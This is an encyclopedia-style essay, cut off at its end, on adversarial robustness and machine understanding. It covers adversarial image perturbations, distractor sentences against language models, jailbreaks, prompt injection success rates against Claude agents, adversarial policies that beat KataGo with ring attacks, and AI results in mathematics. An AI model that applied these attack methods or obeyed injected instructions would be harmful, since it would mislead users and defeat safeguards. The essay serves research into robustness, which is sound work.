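# Adversarial robustness, capability and machine understanding

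## Average-case accuracy, worst-case robustness and what is in dispute

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving right answers when an opponent chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers study it mainly through adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err without changing the right answer. Such inputs can fool image classifiers, language models and the AI agents built on them, including systems that do very well on ordinary tests. People have drawn different conclusions from this about whether such systems understand what they process.

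Attacks on learning systems go back at least to 2004, when researchers were working out how to get spam past filters. Interest grew sharply after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that neural networks with excellent test scores misclassified pictures that looked identical to ones they classified correctly. One altered picture would often fool several networks, even those with different designs or training data (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*), so an accident in training a single network could not explain the errors.

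Goodfellow and colleagues also gave a method for making such pictures that takes little computation. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering its value would increase the model's error, then changes every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that does. Against GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, a step of 0.007 was enough to change the label of a photograph. That is about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record, and it is too small for anyone to see.

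Text can't be changed invisibly, so attackers add irrelevant material instead. One problem in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) is to find the probability of getting at least ten heads in 12 flips of a fair coin when the first two are heads. The answer is 7/128, since at least eight of the remaining ten flips must be heads, and 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences satisfy that. The language model DeepSeek V3 got this right, but when the researchers added a sentence about cats sleeping for most of their lives, it answered 7/32.

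They found such additions by having another language model revise each problem up to 20 times until DeepSeek V3 got it wrong. This worked on 574 (35%) of the 1,618 problems V3 had previously solved. That figure overstates the effect, because when the researchers read the altered problems that also fooled a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, only 60% had kept their original meaning. The others are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. Adding three fixed sentences to 225 problems, without tailoring them to each problem, had an effect much smaller than 35%. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, counting a problem as failed if R1 got it wrong with any of the three.

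### Two measures of error

The usual way to test a model is to collect cases like the ones it will meet and see how often it is wrong. This estimates the average-case risk:

> average-case risk = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct answer. The model is f, and f(x) is its answer. The loss, L, measures how bad that answer is when the correct one is y. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. E is the average over pairs of x and y drawn from the data distribution, which means ordinary cases. With the 0-or-1 loss, average-case risk is the error rate, and average-case performance is how often the model is right on ordinary inputs.

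Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their work on a different quantity, which lets an opponent alter each input before the model receives it:

> worst-case risk = E[ max over d in S of L(f(x + d), y) ]

The symbol d is a change to the input, and x + d is the altered input. S is the set of changes the opponent may make, and "max" means that the opponent picks the one that does the most damage. The right answer y stays the same because S should contain only changes that don't affect it. For small pictures, S commonly allows each pixel's brightness to change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

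The max is taken inside the average, so the opponent picks a new change for every input. An input counts as a failure if even one change in S causes an error. Worst-case robustness is how often a system stays right under these conditions, and robust accuracy, the accuracy on attacked inputs, is the practical measure of it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this average of worst cases with a stricter measure, the highest loss on any possible input, which is even harder to compute.

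A hypothetical example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose a model correctly labels 990 of 1,000 photographs, so its average-case accuracy is 99%. S contains a million possible changes to each photograph, and for 985 of the 990, exactly one of those changes makes the model err. Applying a random change from S to every photograph would lower accuracy by only about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point on average. But an opponent who can find the bad change for each photograph leaves only five correctly labelled, so robust accuracy is 0.5%.

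Goodfellow and colleagues got nearly this result with a real and very simple model. They trained a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of pixel values, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits. When they let each pixel change by a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits easy for a person to read, the error rate rose to 99%. An attacker can find the most damaging change to such a simple model without searching, by shifting every pixel as far as the rules allow, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each shift is modest, but the effects add up across hundreds of pixels.

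### Threat models and defences

A robustness figure means little without the rules of the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls these rules the threat model. They cover the attacker's goal, what changes the attacker may make and by how much, and what the attacker knows. This knowledge ranges from "white-box" access, meaning everything about the model including its parameters, to "black-box" access, where the attacker can at most query the model and see its outputs. The threat model should also include the number of tries, which matters a great deal.

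The rules are harder to write down for language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. A harmful reply is a failure whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to, and researchers usually let attackers write anything. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that whether an attack succeeds is now also a matter of judgment, since nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. The worst-case formula still expresses the idea, but S has no agreed boundary and someone has to decide what L should be.

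The best-known defence, adversarial training, follows directly from the formula. It consists of attacking the training inputs and training the model on the attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network that classified handwritten digits, and its error rate under their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving errors at 86% to 90%. Progress since then has been slow. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy in 2017. The best model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 74%, when the best ordinary accuracy was about 100%. The attack itself accounts for part of the remaining shortfall, because roughly 10% of the attacked pictures in the paper's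 small test with human viewers no longer fitted their original labels.

### Attack success and the true worst case

Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the model fails, and it depends on the attacker as well as the model. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, show this by testing the same four systems, which answered questions about a paragraph of text, against different attacks. Without an attack, the systems averaged about 76% on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping answers. The average fell to about 43% when the attacker ended the paragraph with a distracting sentence that people had checked but nobody had fitted to the system. It fell to 31% when the attacker chose the worst of up to five such sentences, and to 7% when the attacker searched through strings of English words, grammatical or not.

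Studies also differ in whether they count single attempts or any success within a number of attempts. The difference is large for prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material a model reads so that the model will follow them. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface without added safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Claude Opus 5, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) that July, did far better on a different benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a passage reporting that attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within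 15.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will meet, no successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Attackers can also deliberately devise new scenarios rather than draw them at random.

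A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a model that survives an attack may still have weaknesses that the search missed. Uesato and colleagues point out that any attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the true worst-case risk, which may be much higher. They retested published defences for image classifiers with stronger attacks. One defence's accuracy fell from 75% in its original evaluation to zero under the new attack, while adversarial training held up much better, at a little under 47%. Establishing the true worst case requires a proof that covers every allowed change, which no finite number of attacks can provide. Such a proof is easy for the model that sorts 3s from 7s, and researchers have verification methods for some neural networks.

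Deliberate attack also differs from ordinary distribution shift, where the inputs change but nobody chooses them to do harm, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a driverless car first encounters snow. A model can handle one well and the other badly. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, note that most neural networks keep their answers under a lot of random noise, yet for virtually any picture an attacker can find a tiny change that alters the answer. Random testing is also a poor way to discover such weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion, and calculate that a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. The distinction between attack and shift is less clear in practice. The three fixed sentences that Rajeev and colleagues added came from an attack on one model,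 but for other models they are closer to an unlucky shift.

### The disputed argument

Jia and Liang presented their distracting sentences as a way to reward systems that really understand language rather than those that match keywords. Three years earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues had compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that works on natural data but fails elsewhere. The following argument underlies remarks like these.

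1. A system that understood its material would be robust: changes that leave the right answer alone would not overturn its answers.
2. The capability of AI models, meaning their average-case performance on demanding tasks, has risen greatly.
3. Their worst-case robustness has not risen with it.
4. So capability is not understanding, and the rise in the one is no evidence of a rise in the other.

The conclusion requires premise 1 to mean that more understanding brings more robustness. If understanding were all or nothing, the premises would show at most that today's models lack it, and would leave open whether they are getting closer. Premise 1 is about true robustness, but the evidence for premise 3 is measured attack success, which depends on how hard people have tried to attack the models.

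Hardly anyone disputes that capability has risen. Premise 3 is less certain than it was a few years ago. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, found that robustness rose with capability but still lagged behind it, while *AgentPerturb* (2026) found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between the two across ten models.

The philosophical dispute is mostly about premise 1, and how plausible it is depends on what one takes understanding to be. In its favour, people mostly pass the tests that models fail. Jia and Liang's human readers scored 92.6% on the original paragraphs and 89.2% with a distracting sentence added. Against it, optical illusions fool people even though they understand what they see, a parallel that the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) draws at some length. The parallel is limited, because the same review notes that people are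 immune under normal viewing conditions to the adversarial examples that fool machines. Carlini and colleagues concluded more cautiously from the contrast between people and machines that the two make decisions in fundamentally different ways, which does not imply that the machines understand nothing.

There are three views of the argument. Sceptics accept all three of its premises and conclude from the gap between capability and robustness that models do not understand.

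According to the capability view, understanding grows with capability, and adversarial failures are weak evidence against understanding. Its supporters accept that capability has risen but deny that a system that understands must be robust. They can also dispute premise 3 in cases where newer models are harder to attack.

The different-features view is that models grasp real patterns in the data, though not the ones people use. Its defenders can accept premises 2 and 3 but reject premise 1, because a pattern may predict the right answer very well and still reverse under a change too small for a person to notice.

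## The case that the gap shows missing understanding

Sceptics think that AI systems process their material without understanding it, and that adversarial failures show this. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the obstacle the "barrier of meaning", a phrase she took from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, Mitchell (2019) wrote that studies showing a lack of robustness in the best deep-learning systems underscored their lack of humanlike understanding. She doubted that deeper networks and larger datasets alone would get AI past the barrier. *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) explains that machines lack a humanlike understanding of the concepts people are trying to teach them, and that poor robustness is a symptom of this. In an October 2025 post in the newsletter *AI*, about testing AI reasoning models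 on more than simple accuracy, Mitchell was still asking whether they abstract and reason as people do.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames the way neural networks represent things. *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (Tsimenidis, 2020), which discusses Marcus's paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, quotes him as writing that they lack "any explicit representation of a relationship between variables". For example, if x is y's father, then y is x's child, whoever x and y are. Someone who knows this rule can apply it to people they have never heard of. Training adjusts a network's connections until its answers fit the examples, but this doesn't guarantee that the network learns the rule rather than a substitute that agrees with it on those examples.

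Tsimenidis goes much further, claiming that networks memorise their data, fill in the short gaps between examples and fail completely at anything beyond them. Later progress has refuted that claim. Marcus's narrower point still holds, because an opponent who searches for failures is likely to find the cases where the rule and its substitute give different answers.

Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, make the most direct use of adversarial examples. They discuss Goodfellow and colleagues' altered photograph of a panda, which the classifier labelled a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In their view, the classifier had learned spurious correlations about pandas without understanding what it means to be a panda. They mistakenly describe the alteration as white noise, though the attacker had calculated it.

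Garrido-Merchán and Blanco also hold that understanding in the strong sense requires a subject who is aware of a meaning, and that following rules or matching patterns can't supply such a subject. On that definition, the panda example hardly matters, because a classifier that nobody could fool would still not understand. They also accept that training can make models better at resisting attacks. Robustness can count as evidence of understanding only under a weaker definition, such as having and using the concept of a panda.

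### From failure to missing understanding

The sceptical case can rest on the kind of error that attackers produce, or on the fact that the attacks work at all.

Some errors seem impossible for anyone who understands the subject. A person who knows about pandas might mistake one for another bear at dusk, but wouldn't mistake it for a gibbon in a clear photograph. Someone who understands coin flips doesn't change their answer to a problem about them on hearing that cats sleep a lot. If this is right, a single error can show that understanding is missing, however many other answers are correct. But people's sense of which mistakes are compatible with understanding comes from watching other people, who have much the same eyes and brains. A system that processes images and text differently might make a mistake no person would make and still understand the subject.

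The other argument is that a concept should protect whoever has it. Somebody with the concept of a panda applies it wherever it applies, so an attack that leaves the panda a panda should make no difference. Let c(x) stand for whether the concept applies to the input x. If a system's answer depends on that and nothing else, then

> f(x) = g(c(x))

where g turns the verdict into an answer. The changes open to the attacker, S, all leave c alone, so c(x + d) = c(x) for every d in S, and therefore f(x + d) = f(x). The attacker's best change does no more damage than no change at all, and the worst-case risk equals the average-case risk. Robustness would come free with the concept. Nobody who can count apples needs extra lessons to count apples that someone has painted blue.

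This reasoning is valid, and it explains why adversarial training doesn't impress sceptics, because a system that had the concept wouldn't need the training. But a gap between the two risks shows only that the system's answers don't depend solely on the correctly applied concept. A real system has to work out c(x) from pixels or words, and it may have a good concept but a flawed way of telling when the concept applies. It may also fail on a given occasion to do something it is able to do, a distinction that is very important to the capability view. To distinguish these possibilities from a missing concept, we have to examine how a particular system fails.

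### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is the clearest case. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give several reasons to expect robustness in Go. The best programs play far better than any person, so a general lack of ability wouldn't explain a failure. An attacker can make only legal moves. The programs also learn by playing against copies of themselves that are trying to win. The rules determine who has won, so nobody has to judge what counts as a failure.

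Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group then comes off the board. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it however well they play. A living group usually encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. If a surrounded group lacks two eyes, its owner may have to capture the surrounding stones before the opponent captures the group, and the side with more liberties usually wins that race. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one big group is often decisive.

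*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a given position. A search then explores what might follow, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". Even with no search, KataGo played about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe. With 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than any human.

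Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary started from random play, faced frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When choosing a move, it could run KataGo's network to predict the likely reply, but it could not see the network's parameters. A beginner learns little from losing almost every game, so the researchers started with an early, weaker version of KataGo. As the adversary improved, they switched to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search.

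The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary tricked KataGo into passing when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. The researchers blocked this by stopping KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary.

The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. The adversary then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo had many chances to save the ring but took none. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

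KataGo can beat professionals, but it usually lost to the adversary. With no search, it lost all 1,000 games. It lost 97.3% of 1,000 games with 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games with ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet the adversary was a poor player. *Human games* records that a team member who was a novice at Go beat it convincingly.

People can use the strategy without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Large rings are rare in human games, but a straightforward plan produces them reliably, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising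 Failure Modes* (2023).

It is strange that an amateur who knew about rings could give KataGo nine stones and still win, when the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a head start to beat it narrowly by ordinary means. In a match in July 2026, Shin received two stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin lost the first game heavily and won the second by four and a half points after nearly five hours, according to the Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He then won the decider, as Kang reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026).

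Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had not trained against. People have since used rings to beat both, as well as FineArt and Sai. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### Defences and new attacks

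In December 2022 KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started from positions with rings already on the board. This worked against the existing adversary, which lost all 50 games to one of the newer networks. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using rings.

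Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks, which had at least twice as much of this training, and tried two other defences. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in each of which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. New adversaries beat all three defences. The figures below are from Tseng and colleagues, except the 27%, which comes from their summary *Beyond the Board* (2024).

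| Defence | Attack | Visits per move for the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Final adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
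| | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level, so even 512 is a demanding test. The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary took less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program, but it had little success once that program had 4,096 visits. But the defences did not generalise. They stopped the attacks that the program had trained on, and then a new adversary found another ring that worked. The new rings were larger or contained a different arrangement of stones, which are slight differences to a human player.

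The gift attack exploits Go's "superko" rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, rather than rings. The adversary set up a situation in which KataGo gave away two stones and could not recapture because of that rule. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, David Wu reported that the network's outputs in these positions stayed the same when he changed the version of the rule in force. This is a better example than the rings of an error that seems to show ignorance, since the network receives a signal marking the moves that superko forbids. More search largely fixes the error, because the problem is only two or three moves away.

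Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, had more success with a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. In games started from 24 positions containing rings, the original adversary beat this network 24% of the time and a purely convolutional one 70% of the time. However, they didn't train a new adversary against their network, and KataGo's own defences had also done well until someone trained a new adversary against them. KataGo adopted a transformer design in 2026, and *Transformers are here*, from the analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That is an improvement in ordinary play, but after the earlier vision transformer's losses, it would be rash to assume that the new design has removed the weakness.

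### No concept, or a concept that fails on rings

The details of KataGo's failure suggest a more specific problem than having no concept of a living group. The broader conclusion is tempting because we might expect a player with that concept to notice an amateur slowly surrounding a large part of their position.

David Wu offered an explanation in comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information from a point on the board only to its neighbours, so information about a distant liberty has to travel along the group stone by stone. A simple way to count liberties is to keep a running total. A stone that receives a total of three from the east and has one liberty of its own passes four to the west. This works for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, but on a ring the total can travel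 all the way round and pick up the same liberties again. The network might then count a ring's four liberties as eight or twelve, which would be enough to keep a group out of danger.

To avoid the mistake, the network would have to keep track of which points it had already counted, which is harder to learn. The benefit would also be small. David Wu guessed that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the faulty method would work in more than 99.9% of them. Programmers, who presumably know what counting is, make the same mistake when they write code to explore a set of linked points and forget to make it mark the points it has visited.

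David Wu was over 70% confident in the general picture, and some good evidence supports it. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, KataGo stopped misjudging them. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The network's internal activity was fairly similar up to its 25th layer, then diverged sharply in a few places in the 26th. Training on ring positions changed the activity in those same places. KataGo's errors are also not spread over all kinds of position, as we would expect if it could not tell which groups were alive.

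Convolution can't be the whole cause, because the vision transformer was also vulnerable to rings even though it doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The rarity of rings in training is still a plausible cause.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion described what KataGo had learned as a concept "arbitrarily close to, and yet distinct from" that of liberties. This possibility weakens the argument that having a concept protects a program from attack, because a nearly correct concept gives no protection in the few cases where it is wrong, and an adversary looks for those cases. So a successful attack doesn't by itself show whether a program lacks the concept or has one that is nearly right.

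The rest of KataGo's play is hard to explain without some such concept. Go has roughly 10^172 positions, far too many to memorise, and most serious games soon reach one that nobody has seen before. The network still plays very well without trying out any continuations. To do that, it needs some way to tell which groups will survive, because their survival does much to decide who is ahead. Its training includes predicting which player will own each point.

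Garrido-Merchán and Blanco would reply that mechanical processing of signs explains everything a machine does, so there is no need to mention understanding. That may be true of understanding in their strong sense, but talk of concepts is still useful in the more modest sense. If KataGo counts liberties but miscounts them on rings, one can predict which positions it will misjudge and which changes will correct the errors.

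The defence experiments give sceptics a stronger reply. In the nine-round arms race, 18% of KataGo's training games were against an adversary that built rings, so rings were no longer rare. KataGo learned to beat each adversary and then usually lost to the next. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily, even after numerous examples in which it decides the game. A beginner who is told once that a ring can die like any other group can apply this to rings of any size. This fits Marcus's complaint, because the program seems to learn about rings a few varieties at a time instead of learning the beginner's rule, which covers groups of any shape.

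David Wu answers that there are far more varieties of ring than there seem to be. Rings differ in their size, eyes and liberties, and in whether the group inside is alive, which together allow an enormous number of different fights. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but they come up constantly when KataGo plays itself, whereas each adversary settles on one or two kinds of ring and nothing pushes it to explore the others. This is a reasonable explanation of why the training fell short. It also supports much of the sceptics' case, because it implies that little of what KataGo has learned about ordinary fights carries over to rings, while a person's concept of a living group does carry over. KataGo's failure is therefore good evidence that it lacks that fully general concept, but poor evidence that it has no concept of a living group. Sceptics who want the stronger conclusion have to argue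 that a concept which doesn't generalise in this way isn't a concept at all.

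## The case that capability is the better guide to understanding

KataGo only plays Go, so a single blind spot matters a lot when judging what it understands. General-purpose language models have a record on a much wider range of tasks, and supporters of the capability view base their argument on it, especially on the hardest tasks.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) of a "neverending shell game" in which people dismiss whatever AI has just done and promise to reconsider at the next achievement. In the title of a later post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he mocks the phrase "stochastic parrots", which dates from 2021 and describes language models as stringing words together without grasping their meaning.

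### The record in mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems written by expert mathematicians. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps most of them private. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the 43 most difficult problems make up Tier 4. A model can reason at length and run Python programs before submitting an answer, which a computer marks.

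In July 2025 the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was 6.3%, and most leading models scored zero (Wolf, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Willison, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026) and reported a score of 97.6% (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*), which is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems. The model also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved (量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026).

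The early and late scores aren't strictly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so earlier models may have lost marks for right answers. But those 19 problems were 38% of the original 50, too few to explain a rise of 91 percentage points.

The most famous result came in November. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers are spread. Let π(n) be the number of primes up to n, and let Li(n) be the estimate we get by treating each whole number x as if it had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that for some fixed number C,

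> |π(n) − Li(n)| ≤ C √n ln(n) for every n from 2 upwards

For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is wrong by only about 38,000.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Volunteers verified it within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiled and that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis. They then ran the proof through several independent checking programs, two of which have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors,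 as described in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Why memorised shortcuts explain this poorly

A sceptic can explain many good test scores by saying that the model had seen similar questions, or had found a superficial pattern that happened to give the right answers. These explanations are much harder to apply to the record in mathematics, since no model could have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis when none existed.

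Tier 4 needs more care because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems, with their solutions. If its models had benefited from this access, they should have done better on those 28 than on the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. The difference could be chance, but memorisation would tend to produce the opposite result. GPT-6 Astra missed so few problems that it must have solved nearly all of the ones OpenAI had no access to.

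The capability view can be put as a comparison of probabilities. Let U be the hypothesis that a system understands its material, N the hypothesis that it relies on shortcuts, and E some piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule,

> P(U | E) / P(N | E) = [P(U) / P(N)] × [P(E | U) / P(E | N)]

The last factor measures how strongly E favours one hypothesis over the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a system which understands mathematics has a 5% chance of solving a famous open problem, and one that relies on shortcuts has a 0.05% chance. Solving it multiplies the odds that a system understands, rather than relies on shortcuts, by 100. Suppose also that a determined attacker can make 95% of shortcut systems fail, and 80% of systems that understand. A successful attack then multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, which hardly changes them.

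Sceptics can accept the formula but dispute the 80% figure. If only 5% of systems with understanding would fail under attack, the same failure would cut the odds that the system understands by a factor of 19. So the disagreement is about how often a system that understands something would still fail when attacked, which may vary a good deal with the kind of attack.

### What sceptics say about the mathematical record

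Gary Marcus, whose criticism of neural networks is part of the sceptical case, called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing" but listed reasons not to read too much into it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided Claude for months. The work also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had already written in Lean. Few other fields have anything like them. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over chess champion Garry Kasparov, which was impressive but led to little outside chess.

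The point about human guidance is right for this proof, but other results needed much less of it. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an internal model. There were 372, and a single AI agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and only 21% were counterexamples. The low share of counterexamples matters because a program can sometimes stumble on one by trying many candidates, while a general proof has to cover every case.

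First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours, with no human input allowed. Thirty experts marked the solutions without knowing which system had written them. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, and a system that academics had built around the same model solved nine.

OpenAI's model worked on about 4,000 problems to produce its 372 results. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about such evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They chose 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed and gave five models the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. This low score reflects the difficulty of the problems as much as the models' limitations, since mathematicians hadn't solved them either.

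Adamczewski and Bloom also note that proofs can range from copying a solution in the literature to recombining known techniques into a new one. It can be hard to tell where a given proof falls. Mathematicians also build most of their proofs out of known techniques, so a sceptic who says that models recombine without understanding would need to explain what a person does in such cases that a model doesn't.

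Marcus's point about Lean is the most relevant to robustness. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 correct steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. Without checking, the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. With a checker that rejects every wrong step, the model can retry each rejected step and will finish after attempting about 1,010 steps on average. A model that makes many mistakes can therefore still produce a machine-checked proof. Leech and colleagues record that OpenAI had to withdraw three of its October proofs within days, while Aaronson noted in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retracting.

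But the checker can only reject invalid steps. It can't identify which valid steps lead toward a proof. If there were 50 valid steps to choose from at each point, there would be about 10^34 possible sequences of 20 steps, nearly all of them useless. It's hard to see how a collection of superficial patterns could make the right choices throughout a proof as long as Alpöge's, even with expert help. FrontierMath's rules also allow models only Python and some standard mathematical libraries, so a proof checker can't account for the Tier 4 scores.

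Marcus's doubt about generality is harder to settle with mathematics. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, are some evidence against that doubt. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But these puzzles still have definite goals, and many of the tasks Marcus has in mind, in medicine or business, do not.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object on different grounds. They think people should be able to grasp and share a proof, and that it should give insight into why the theorem is true. Rubinstein's draft explanation of the Riemann proof, written with the help of AI models, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. Their objection is mainly about what mathematicians have gained, and Claude might have had a good grasp of ideas that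 nobody has yet extracted from the code. But explaining well is one of the usual signs of understanding, and First Proof's reviewers found that the models' explanations were generally weak, even when the mathematics was right.

Unlike any benchmark score, a proof covers every case of its theorem, so no opponent will ever find an n that breaks the bound on the primes. But that guarantee doesn't extend to Claude, which could have written every line of the proof and still follow an instruction hidden in a web page.

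### Competence and performance

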